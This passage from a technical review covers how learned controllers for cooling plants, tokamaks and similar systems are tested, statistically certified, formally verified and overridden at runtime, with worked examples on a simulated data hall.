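| Simulation | Bad responses to faults that nobody would stage on a real plant | Errors caused by physics missing from the simulator |
| Hardware in the loop | Late messages, wrong units, limiters that override commands | How the full-size plant responds |
| Shadow mode | Odd commands on live data, faulty sensors, conditions outside the operating envelope | How the plant would have answered the controller's own commands |
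| Limited live control | The real response, in one area or a narrow range | Behaviour in other seasons, or with the controller running everything |
| Full authority | Interactions across the whole plant | Rare failures, until one happens |

### The stages in practice

A failure in simulation damages no real equipment, so simulation is the place to look for failures. In the LC-Opt simulator, the best policy kept groups of servers between 20 and 40 °C for 95.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a rule-based controller. On a simulated plant with 15 cabinets instead of the five it had trained on, the policy kept them in that range for 86.2% of the time. Naug and colleagues say that the simulator's digital twin matches the behaviour of Frontier's real cooling system, but they also added valves that control the coolant to each group of servers, and a match with the original system is not evidence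 that those valves behave realistically.

For hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers usually connect the real control computer to a simulated plant. At DIII-D, a minimum beam power that training had not included overrode the policy's commands. A test with the machine's actual control software could have exposed this before the discharge. The LC-Opt plan uses a small physical plant instead of a simulated one. The small plant's weakness is that it holds less water than a full-size plant and its temperatures respond faster.

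In shadow mode, the controller receives live measurements and computes commands, but the software only records them. Engineers can count how often the controller would have broken a limit on its commands and how often the plant left the operating envelope. But the measurements always reflect the old controller's actions. In the invented data hall, for example, the existing controller might hold the air at 24 °C with a cooling effort of 0.385, while the learned controller receives that same reading at every step and computes 0.3. The log would show a small, steady difference that looks like an energy saving. If the plant applied the 0.3 command, the air would warm by 0.11 °C per step and pass 27 °C in about two and a quarter hours, unless the learned controller raised its effort as the air warmed. The log can't show whether it would, because the air never got warmer than 24 °C.

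Shadow mode is harder to interpret when the controller has an integral term. The controller's commands are recorded but not applied, so they have no effect on the error. The integral therefore keeps growing, and the recorded commands drift away from what the controller would do if it were running the system.

In a limited live trial, the learned controller runs a small part of the real system. Luo and colleagues list earlier trials in a single room, on one floor of an office building, and on the hot-water tanks and heat pumps of 20 houses. A small trial limits the damage, but it can also hide a fault. If a learned controller runs one of ten coolers in a hall and cools too little, the nine under conventional control will compensate, and the problem will appear only when the learned controller runs all ten.

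### Trying commands in a digital twin first

A digital twin can simulate some of the plant's response to a controller's actions, which shadow mode can't show. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that keeps a collection of trained policies and continually corrects its twin with live sensor data. At each step, several policies each propose an action and the twin simulates the results. The software replaces any unsafe action with the nearest safe one and picks the best candidate, which an engineer can check before it goes to the plant.

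The team tested part of this scheme on a digital twin of a real data centre. A policy that controlled only the air handlers saved 3.08% of cooling energy compared with conventional rules, and one that also chose the chilled-water temperature saved 4.09%. Both kept the air entering the servers within 18–27 °C and 30–60% relative humidity throughout. These results are predictions from the twin, not measurements from the live plant, although the abstract describes case studies on a real-world cooling system.

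The paper checks the twin against real data for six quantities, including the temperature of the air returning from the servers and the power of the chillers, and finds average errors between 0.5% and 2.9%. The six do not include inlet temperature or humidity, which are the two quantities the limits apply to, so the claim of full compliance depends on predictions with no published accuracy. The error in total cooling power is 1.86%, nearly half the larger saving, although some of it may cancel when the same twin simulates both controllers.

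The twin was also used to train and filter the policies and to choose the winner. The paper argues that choosing the best of a varied set guarantees a result at least as good as any member of the set. This is true of performance in the twin, but not necessarily on the real plant. If ten policies are equally good on the real plant and the twin's score for each is off by a random amount, the winner's score will on average be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations of that error.

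### What failure-free running can prove

Suppose that failures arrive independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95% upper limit on $\lambda$ is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

If a controller's failure rate is constant, showing with 95% confidence that it is below $\lambda$ per hour takes about $3/\lambda$ hours of operation without a failure. A month without a failure, or 720 hours, rules out only rates above about one failure every ten days. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour takes 34 years, and 10⁻⁷ takes 3,400 years. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one failure occurs during the test, the 3 becomes 4.7 at 95% confidence, so the test has to last more than 50% longer. A protection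 system that acts on demand needs about $3/p$ demands without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its probability of failure per demand is below $p$.

A hundred identical halls could accumulate 34 years of operation in four months, but a heatwave could hit all of them at once, and four months may include no summer. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) lists the conditions that make the calculation valid. The inputs during the test must have the same distribution as those in later use. The chance of failure must not depend on what happened before, the records must include every failure, and no unnoticed factor may affect the result. Ladkin describes software that soon stopped working as intended when assessors switched on a GPS jammer, although its developer had been sure it did not depend on GPS.

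In a cooling plant, steps a short time apart are not independent, because a hall that is too warm now will probably still be too warm in five minutes. Counting days instead of steps helps, and a tokamak team can count discharges. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives a more formal method for calculating the least confidence that an assessor with a few stated prior beliefs should have after a series of tests that may be correlated.

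Changing the controller weakens the evidence already collected. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can add a new fault of any severity, and that only another long failure-free run seems able to rule this out. They also show how slowly testing and repair can improve reliability. In one command and control system, a twelvefold increase in testing, with a repair after each failure, increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

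Learned controllers are repaired by retraining. Luo and colleagues retrained theirs every day, so no version ran for more than about 24 hours. One day without failures, taken alone, rules out only failure rates above one every eight hours. Pooling the days gives a much lower upper limit on the failure rate, but only if each new version is at least as safe as the last, which a record without failures can't prove.

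According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing most strongly at SIL 4, where the required hours of testing are hardest to achieve, even though another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### Getting more from fewer hours

A simulator can run faster than real time, but rare failures still take many runs to find. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives a baseline failure rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ per run for a legged robot. At that rate, it takes about 2,800 runs on average to observe one failure and 280,000 to observe a hundred. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) notes that the relative error of the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of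 failures. A hundred failures therefore give an error of about 10%.

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions common in the test and then corrects for having done so. If conditions $x$ occur in reality with probability density $p(x)$ and the tester draws them from $q(x)$ instead, the estimated failure probability is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q$$

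Suppose a severe load surge hits the data hall on one day in 10,000 and the controller fails on a tenth of those days. Plain simulation would produce about one failure per 100,000 simulated days. A tester who puts a surge into half of 1,000 simulated days sees about 50 failures. The tester weights each failure by the surge's real probability divided by its simulated probability, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or 10⁻⁵ per day, which matches the true rate.

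This method requires the tester to know $p$. If surges actually come once in 1,000 days, the true risk is ten times the estimate, and more runs won't reveal the mistake. The test distribution must also include every kind of failure, as *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states explicitly. If the tester never draws a stuck valve, the estimate leaves out that risk.

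Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare failure by splitting it into steps. If the air passes 25 °C on 10% of days, 26 °C on 10% of those, and 27 °C on 10% of those, the overall probability is 0.1%, and each step is easy to measure. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of tests for self-driving cars, reports that practitioners already use such methods but struggle when a scenario has many dimensions. The method also assumes that the plant gets noticeably closer to failure before it fails, but Littlewood and Strigini observe that software often fails on a specific, non-obvious combination of inputs, not because some stress gets too high.

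Adaptive stress testing trains a second RL policy to make the controller fail. This policy controls disturbances, such as sensor noise and load, and is rewarded for causing failures with disturbances that are as likely as possible. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) cites work that applies the idea to collision avoidance in aircraft and ships. The method produces a list of failures to fix but doesn't estimate the failure rate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that searches of this type usually cover a limited part of the failure space, so a search that finds no failures may have missed some.

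Off-policy evaluation uses the plant's own logs. It estimates how a new policy would have performed by giving more weight to logged runs in which the old controller happened to act as the new one would. For a run of many steps, the weight is a product of ratios,

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the old controller. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* explains why this rarely works in industry. Most industrial controllers always choose the same action in a given state, so if the new policy prefers another, the weight is zero and the log provides no information. Random variation in the old controller helps less than one might hope. If it had chosen the new policy's action half of the time, only one logged hour in 4,096 would match over twelve five-minute steps. The method also assumes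 that the plant hasn't changed since the log, so it can't allow for worn equipment. The survey concludes that it needs further development before process plants can rely on it.

### DEPLOY-RL

Most test runs far from the boundary between safe and unsafe regions are wasted. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) looks for neighbouring test points where a driving controller passes one and fails the other, then narrows the gap between them. It compares this method with a full grid of 1,152 trials. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) combine a boundary search with a statistical rule for approving policies. They tested it on a digital twin of a paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant.

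The owner first writes a "deployment contract", which defines a distribution of operating conditions, 70% normal and 30% with stresses such as sensor noise, delay and drift. It also names a fallback controller. Under the contract, a policy counts as safe if it fails in at most 5% of runs drawn from this distribution, and the approval rule may wrongly approve a policy at most 10% of the time.

Each run gets a score that starts at 1 and loses points for time outside the limits, tail risk and slow recovery. A run fails if it scores below 0.8. Time outside the limits has a weight of 0.5, so a run that spends a fifth of its time outside them loses 0.1 and still passes if the other two penalties total no more than 0.1.

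The search fits a statistical model to the scores so far, with a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ at every stress level $x$. It tests next wherever

$$-|\mu(x) - 0.8| + \beta\,\sigma(x) + \gamma\,w(x)$$

is highest, with the terms suitably scaled. These are places close to the pass mark, poorly known, and likely under the contract, which is what $w$ measures. A small neural network, the certifier, then turns a summary of the search into a predicted risk $\hat p$ that the policy is unsafe.

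To find out how far to trust $\hat p$, the team applied the certifier to about 500 other policies whose failure rates the team had measured in separate runs. Each policy gets an error score, which is $1 - \hat p$ if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The safety margin $q$ is the 451st smallest of the 500 scores. This method is conformal, meaning it uses the ranking of past errors and makes no assumption about their distribution. If the new policy comes from the same population as the 500, there is at most a 10% chance that its error exceeds $q$.

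| Condition | Decision | Example with $q = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat p + q \le 0.05$ | Deploy | $\hat p = 0.01$ |
| $\hat p > 0.05$ | Reject | $\hat p = 0.08$ |
| Otherwise | Abstain and use the fallback | $\hat p = 0.04$ |

An unsafe policy can be approved only if its $\hat p$ is at most 0.05. Its error is then at least 0.95, far above any $q$ that permits approval, so the 10% limit follows. The rule can approve nothing if 50 or more of the calibration policies are unsafe and have a $\hat p$ below 0.95, because $q$ then exceeds 0.05. Otherwise, the rule either never abstains or abstains only when $\hat p$ is in a narrow band just under 0.05.

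Averaged over the two plants, 4.4% of the policies DEPLOY-RL approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best baseline in the main comparison. DEPLOY-RL reached a definite decision (approval or rejection) for 88.6% of policies, and its search took 152 simulated runs, compared with 320 for that baseline. A second comparison includes a stronger baseline, an older boundary search called Straddle. With every method set to decide 85% of cases, DEPLOY-RL wrongly approved 4.8% and Straddle 7.2%, and Straddle needed 185 runs. DEPLOY-RL therefore needed about 18% fewer runs than the best alternative, rather than half as many as claimed.

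### What the guarantee covers

The 10% limit is an average over policies and calibration sets. Like the error rate of a medical test, it applies to the procedure, not specifically to the policy the owner is considering. It also limits wrong approvals as a share of all policies tested, so if the rule approves only one policy in five, the guarantee still holds when half of the approvals are wrong. The 4.4% is a share of approved policies, and the theorem does not limit that figure.

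The 500 calibration policies came from 18 training configurations with 28 random starts each. If a developer trains 50 policies and submits only the one with the best simulated score, that policy comes from a different population, and Jang and colleagues list such selection among the things that break the guarantee. Resubmitting is just as bad, because if each retrained but still unsafe version has a 10% chance of approval, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the first ten will be approved. An assessor could apply the same selection to the calibration set, but producing 500 policies that are each the best of 50 would take 25,000 training runs.

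The count of 152 runs leaves out calibration. The paper suggests at least 500 runs to measure each calibration policy's failure rate, or 250,000 runs for the set. An owner with a single policy can more simply use the $3/p$ rule. If the policy completes 60 runs drawn from the contract without a failure, the owner can be 95% confident that it fails in less than 5% of such runs. A policy that fails in 3% of runs would usually fail at least once in 60, so borderline cases need several hundred runs. DEPLOY-RL may save runs in those cases if many policies share the same calibration.

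All of the evidence depends on the simulator and the contract. When conditions differed from the contract by 10%, the share of wrong approvals rose to 7.2%. At 30% it reached 19.4%, or 9.2% if the team kept recalibrating. Jang and colleagues recommend also checking the twin's accuracy and using shadow mode, and call their method a gate, not a complete answer to the simulation gap. Abstaining does not guarantee safety either. The fallback is a version of robust MPC with tighter limits, and robust MPC, a cautious form of model predictive control, had a failure figure of 11.2% in the main comparison.

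The permitted error rates are also far higher than those of a safety function. A paper-mill run lasts eight hours, so a policy that fails in 5% of runs fails about once a week. That is roughly 600 times HSE's threshold of 10⁻⁵ per hour, although most of these failures would spoil paper rather than create danger. Stricter settings quickly become impractical, because to limit wrong approvals to one in 100,000 by this method, the team would need about 100,000 calibration policies, each with its own measured failure rate.

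## Mathematical verification of neural-network controllers

A simulated run tests one starting state and one sequence of events. A mathematical proof can cover every starting state in a range at once, so it has no sampling error. For a learned controller, the usual claim is

$$x_t \notin X_{\text{unsafe}} \quad \text{for every } x_0 \in X_0 \text{ and every } t \le H, \qquad \text{where } x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t)).$$

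Here $X_0$ is the set of starting states, $\pi$ the frozen policy, $f$ a model of the plant and $H$ the horizon. Some methods drop the horizon and prove that the model never reaches an unsafe state. A verifier is a program that looks for such a proof. It returns "verified" if it finds one, "falsified" if it finds a starting state that leads to an unsafe state, and "unknown" if it runs out of time or precision.

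### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes, for each time step, a set that contains every state the model could be in. Each round has four steps:

1. Take a set that contains all possible current states.
2. Compute bounds on the commands that the network could issue anywhere in that set.
3. Apply the plant model to the states and commands, which gives a set containing all possible next states.
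4. Check whether the new set overlaps the unsafe region, then start again from the new set.

The computed sets may include states the model cannot reach, but they never omit states it can reach. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe region, the model is safe up to the time horizon. If one does, the model may be able to reach an unsafe state, or the overlap may contain only states it cannot reach.

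The data hall from the hazard analysis shows how false alarms arise. Its temperature follows $T_{t+1} = T_t + 0.5 - 1.3\,u_t$ and must stay at or below 27 °C. Suppose training produced the policy $u = 0.5\,(T - 25)$, clamped between 0 and 1, and the temperature starts between 25.5 and 26.5 °C.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, tracks the range of each quantity separately. Cooling effort lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so the method combines the hottest air with the weakest cooling and gets 26.5 + 0.5 − 1.3 × 0.25, or about 26.68 °C. That combination can't happen, because this policy cools hardest when the air is hottest. Substituting the policy into the model gives the true relation, $T_{t+1} = 0.35\,T_t + 16.75$.

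| | Naive intervals (°C) | True range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.50 to 26.50 | 25.50 to 26.50 |
| After one step | 25.03 to 26.68 | 25.68 to 26.03 |
| After two steps | 24.44 to 27.16 | 25.74 to 25.86 |

The naive upper bound passes 27 °C after two steps, which is a false alarm. The naive range grows by 65% per step while the true range shrinks by 65%, so a longer horizon makes the overestimate larger. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early tools for complete control loops often had significant over-approximation errors.

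Tighter methods keep the link between $T$ and $u$ by writing both in terms of the same unknown. Let $s$ be any number between −1 and 1. The starting temperature is $26 + 0.5s$, the cooling effort is $0.5 + 0.25s$, and the next temperature is

$$26 + 0.5s + 0.5 - 1.3\,(0.5 + 0.25s) = 25.85 + 0.175s,$$

which is exactly the true range. Verifiers do the same with many unknowns. Some describe sets by linear formulas in shared unknowns (zonotopes), and others by polynomials with an error interval added (Taylor models).

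The exact calculation also covers any number of steps. In the model, air that starts between 25.5 and 26.5 °C is still in that range after one step, so the same argument applies to every later step and the air stays in the range forever. The naive calculation can't support this conclusion because its range after one step is wider than the starting range.

### Bound propagation through a network

A real policy is rarely one line of algebra. Many networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function called ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Weighted sums are linear and cause no trouble. The difficulty is the kink in the ReLU at zero. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier, encloses it between two straight lines. If the input $z$ lies between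 $-a$ and $b$, with both positive, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{b\,(z + a)}{a + b}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The verifier starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with whichever line keeps the bound valid, until it has a straight-line bound in terms of the original inputs. It treats the policy and the plant model as one long formula, so the bound can apply directly to the next temperature.

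In the data hall, the clamp that stops $u$ from going negative is a ReLU. If the air starts between 24.5 and 26.5 °C, then $z = 0.5\,(T-25)$ lies between −0.25 and 0.75. The upper bound on the next temperature is 27.0 °C with slope $\alpha = 0$ and 26.03 °C, the true maximum, with $\alpha = 1$. α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes automatically to tighten the bounds.

If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the set of inputs and bounds each part separately, a method known as branch and bound. Even with naive intervals, splitting the original starting range in half lowers the two-step bound from 27.16 to 26.51 °C, which removes the false alarm. But the number of parts doubles with each state variable whose range is halved, so halving all 12 variables of a drone model gives 4,096 parts. α,β-CROWN is fast largely because a graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of parts at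 the same time.

### Certificates

A certificate is a function of the state that satisfies an inequality at every step, and the inequality implies that the property holds for all time. The verifier therefore has to check only a single step, but for every state in a region.

A Lyapunov function $V$ proves that the plant settles at a target state $x^*$. It is zero at $x^*$, positive everywhere else, and satisfies

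$$V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t)$$

for some positive $\kappa$, throughout a region that the plant cannot leave. The data hall's policy settles at 25.77 °C. The squared distance from that temperature is a Lyapunov function for the starting range above, and it shrinks by 88% per step.

A barrier certificate $B$ proves that the plant never enters an unsafe state, without requiring it to settle anywhere. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, require $B \ge 0$ on every starting state, $B < 0$ on every unsafe state, and

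$$\frac{dB}{dt} + \alpha(B) \ge 0 \quad \text{wherever } B \ge 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is now an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. As the plant approaches the boundary, $B$ may fall only more and more slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. For a plant that moves in steps, it is enough that $B$ never goes from nonnegative to negative. In the data hall, $B = 27 - T$ works. While the air is between 25 and 27 °C,

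$$B_{t+1} = 0.35\,B_t + 0.8,$$

which cannot be negative. (Below 25 °C there is no cooling, but one step adds only 0.5 °C.) Engineers can also use barrier functions to correct a controller's commands during operation.

Supermartingale certificates apply to plants with random disturbances, where no function is sure to fall at every step. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, use the condition

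$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X_{t+1}) \mid X_t\big] - f(X_t) \le l(X_t),$$

where $l$ sets how much $f$ may change on average and depends on the property. In their example, a robot moves 0.01 closer to its target with probability 3/4 and slips back by the same distance with probability 1/4. Its distance from the target falls by 0.005 per step on average, which proves that it will eventually arrive, with probability one. For safety, $l$ can be zero. If $f$ is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and starts at 0.01, then the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. An owner who wants to limit the probability of any violation needs a guarantee of this kind.

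### Finding a certificate and checking it

The data hall's certificates are easy to guess. For a larger plant, developers can train a second neural network to act as the certificate. In the usual loop, described by Henzinger and colleagues, a learner trains the policy and the certificate together, and a verifier searches the whole region for a state where an inequality fails. The learner adds any counterexample to its training data and retrains. The loop ends when the verifier finds a proof or time runs out. The learner can use any method, however unreliable, because the guarantee comes only from the verifier.

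A proof covers only the stated property. The policy above never takes the air from below 27 °C to above it, but it fails the hall's first requirement, that air at or below 25.5 °C stays there. With $B = 25.5 - T$, a verifier would return 25.5 °C as a counterexample, since the next temperature is 25.68 °C. Changing the policy to $u = 0.5\,(T - 24.6)$ fixes this, because air at 25.5 °C then cools to 25.42 °C.

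### What current verifiers can handle

The best public record for complete control loops is an annual competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its eighth edition, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The results below are for the full set of starting states.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Time covered | Result |
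|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | Three tools verified it, in 7 to 11 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | Three tools verified it, in 3 to 7 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | Two tools verified it, in 135 and 412 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | All four verified it, in 2 to 33 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | CORA took 33 s and CROWN-Reach 58 min; JuliaReach could not decide |
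| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | No tool verified it |

(For the rigid body, the report's table lists immrax's result as falsified, but its text says verified. The row leaves that result out.)

The two navigation rows show how much training can affect verification time. Both networks have the same size and do the same task, but the developers trained the second on whole sets of possible states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster. An owner who will need a proof should therefore ask for set-based training before training starts.

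The difficulty of verification depends on more than network size. The docking benchmark has simple dynamics but a nonlinear speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Simulations looked stable, yet the set CORA computed grew uncontrollably. In a benchmark for balancing a pole on a cart, the controller issues 500 commands in ten seconds, and each one adds some error to the bounds. CORA verified this benchmark only after the starting range of each of the four variables was cut to 40% of its width, which leaves under 3% of the original volume.

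Verifiers are also good at finding faults. Three of the tools each found a violation in an airplane controller with 12 state variables in less than seven seconds. But progress on the harder proofs is slow. The set of solved problems barely changed from 2025, and the main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut the time for one proof from 40 minutes to 14.

The benchmarks are all far simpler than the tokamak control problem. The TCV policy has roughly four times as many parameters as the docking network and issues 10,000 commands per second, while the quadrotor proof covers 50 commands in total. The competition's plant models are short lists of equations, whereas the TCV simulator is slow to run even from a single starting state. Controllers for cooling plants issue commands less often, but one that retrains every day, as BCOOLER did, would need a new proof every day.

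Checking a network by itself is easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares tools for this task, and α,β-CROWN came first. The organisers give 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, which is sensible because other people will rely on the tools' answers. Such a tool could prove that a policy always applies a cooling effort of at least 0.75 when the air is above 26.5 °C. The proof needs no model of the hall, but it does not show whether 0.75 is enough.

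Neural certificates also become harder to verify as the networks grow. Henzinger and colleagues used a specialised verifier to check neural barrier functions for a satellite with six state variables. It proved a 16-neuron function correct in 50 seconds and a 32-neuron one in 253 seconds, but a 128-neuron function was still undecided after two hours. *Hyperlyve* (2026) presents a method built for neural Lyapunov functions, which verified an 80-neuron one in 1,519 seconds. On the same function, the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN neither proved nor disproved anything in two hours. Hyperlyve's developers ran that comparison themselves and had to divide each problem into boxes to suit α,β-CROWN, so an expert user might get better results from it.

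### Checking a certificate during operation

A full proof covers many states that the plant will never visit. Henzinger and colleagues instead check the certificate only where the plant could go next. At each step, their monitor uses the satellite's current state and thrust limits to compute every state the satellite could reach within a set lookahead time. The monitor does not need access to the policy's internals. If the reachable set touches the unsafe region, the monitor checks the barrier's inequality along the part of the boundary within reach. A ReLU network is linear as long as the same neurons stay active, so each check reduces to a small set of linear inequalities.

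In simulation, the checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, compared with a control interval of 100 milliseconds. The monitor found faults in the 128-neuron function, which the offline verifier had failed to prove valid or invalid. It raised a warning on 5 of 323 runs with a four-second lookahead and on 164 with a 20-second lookahead, because a short lookahead covers too few states to reach the faulty part of the certificate.

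The method's guarantee requires every check to finish before the next observation, but 16 milliseconds is only the average time, so the slowest check may not finish soon enough. Henzinger and colleagues note that checks take longer near the certificate's boundary, where the monitor has more inequalities to examine, and that a warning there may come too late for a fail-safe to act. An offline proof, by contrast, is finished before anyone connects the controller. The monitor reduces the work of verification, but it predicts future states with the same kind of plant model as an offline proof and doesn't make that model more accurate.

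### A proof about the model

The strongest argument against verification is that a proof about $f$ may not hold for the plant the owner has to run. Every difference between simulation and reality in the tokamak experiments would also be a difference between a proof's assumptions and reality, and even differences that look minor can invalidate a proof. In the competition, three tools verified a pendulum controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The tool immrax assumes continuous updates, and under that assumption the same controller violates its specification. Similarly, a proof for the training rate would not have covered the DIII-D experiments, where the policies issued commands more often than in training.

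Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its results. The rounding matters only when a property holds by a tiny margin, and an engineer can avoid the problem by proving a slightly stricter limit than the plant needs.

The standard reply to the larger objection is to put the model's error into the proof. The model becomes $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t), w_t)$, where $w_t$ can take any value within stated bounds at every step. Li and colleagues give a Lyapunov version,

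$$V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t) + \psi(w_t), \qquad \psi(w_t) \le \nu.$$

If $\nu/\kappa \le \rho$, a plant that starts with $V \le \rho$ stays there, provided its next state stays inside the box of states that the verifier checked. At the edge, where $V = \rho$, the decrease of $\kappa\rho$ offsets the largest possible disturbance.

For the data hall, the barrier function shows how much error the proof can absorb. If the real temperature rises by $w_t$ more than the model predicts, then

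$$B_{t+1} = 0.35\,B_t + 0.8 - w_t,$$

so the air stays at or below 27 °C as long as the error never exceeds 0.8 °C per step. A surge that doubles the servers' heat counts as an error of 0.5 °C, so the proof covers the hall's second requirement with 0.3 °C to spare. It would also cover a cooler that had lost 60% of its capacity, if nothing else went wrong. It does not cover a dead cooler, which at full effort means an error of 1.3 °C, and the hall still needs its fallback controller for that.

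This answers the objection by replacing a vague worry that the model may be wrong with a number people can check, but the number is hard to justify. Some bounds come from physics, such as the rated power of the servers. Others have to come from operating records, which have the same limits as any failure-free test. At 95% confidence, a year without an error above 0.8 °C is still consistent with a true rate of up to about three such errors a year, and that figure holds only for commands like the old controller's.

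Some bounds are also too large to be useful. If the hall's engineers could guarantee a bound of only 0.9 °C instead of 0.8 °C, the proof would fail because the air could reach 27.1 °C. On EXL-50U, the sensor correction that Xing and colleagues fitted changed from one discharge to the next, so a proof would have to cover every value it might take. A proof's coverage also depends on how the error is modelled. JuliaReach modelled the small disturbance in the unicycle benchmark as an unknown constant, so its proof covers a fixed offset but not a disturbance that changes during the run.

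Since the assumptions may stop holding after deployment, Giacobbe and colleagues test the certificate against the plant's actual behaviour. Their monitor watches whether $f$ falls as fast as the supermartingale inequality requires. A single increase proves nothing in a random system, so the monitor accumulates evidence in a number $M$, which starts at 1. After each observation it updates

$$M \leftarrow M\,(1 + \lambda W),$$

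where $W$ is positive if $f$ changed by more than the allowed amount, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is a stake that the monitor sets beforehand. While the inequality holds, $M$ cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The monitor raises an alarm at 20.

For the robot, a slip gives $W = 0.75$ and a forward step gives $W = -0.25$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a slip multiplies $M$ by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the chance of a slip doubled to 1/2, $M$ would typically reach 20 after about 32 steps.

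Smaller changes take much longer to detect. In a simulated building that lost 8% of its heating, the best version of the monitor raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations. With readings every five minutes, that would be ten and a half days. A 12% loss took 732 observations, or two and a half days. The 5% limit applies only to false alarms, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the certificate still holds. In another test, a standard linear controller lost 5% of its control effort and broke the inequality at every observation, yet each version of the monitor failed to detect the violation in more than half of the runs.

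## Checking and overriding actions in operation

The monitors that Giacobbe and colleagues tested raise an alarm but do not change the controller's commands. Runtime assurance checks each proposed action before it reaches the equipment and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) write in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that it should keep the plant within its limits and otherwise change the controller's commands as little as possible. The checker treats the controller as a black box, so it works the same way for a neural network, a conventional program or a human operator.

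### The Simplex architecture

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes Simplex as a 20-year-old design for process-control systems. It has an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified, a trusted fallback controller, and a decision module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

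The instructor has to brake while braking can still help. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. The decision module therefore has to know which states are recoverable, meaning that the fallback can keep the plant within its limits from then on. At each step it does the following:

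1. Predict the state that the proposed action would lead to.
2. Check whether that state is recoverable.
3. If it is, pass the action on. If not, use the fallback's action.

If the plant starts in a recoverable state and the model is right, it never leaves the recoverable states.

Engineers can compute the set of recoverable states in advance, which makes step 2 fast, but for complex plants this computation is often intractable or gives a set much smaller than the true one. The alternative is to simulate the fallback from the predicted state and confirm that it brings the plant to a known safe condition, such as a standstill, though longer simulations accumulate more prediction error. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) adds that proofs computed during operation give the advanced controller the most freedom but may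 miss their deadlines on small embedded computers.

Simulating the fallback also lets the system carry on with the last plan that passed the check if the fallback can't find a safe plan at some step. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that such checks can replace advance verification of the fallback, so the fallback can itself be a neural network.

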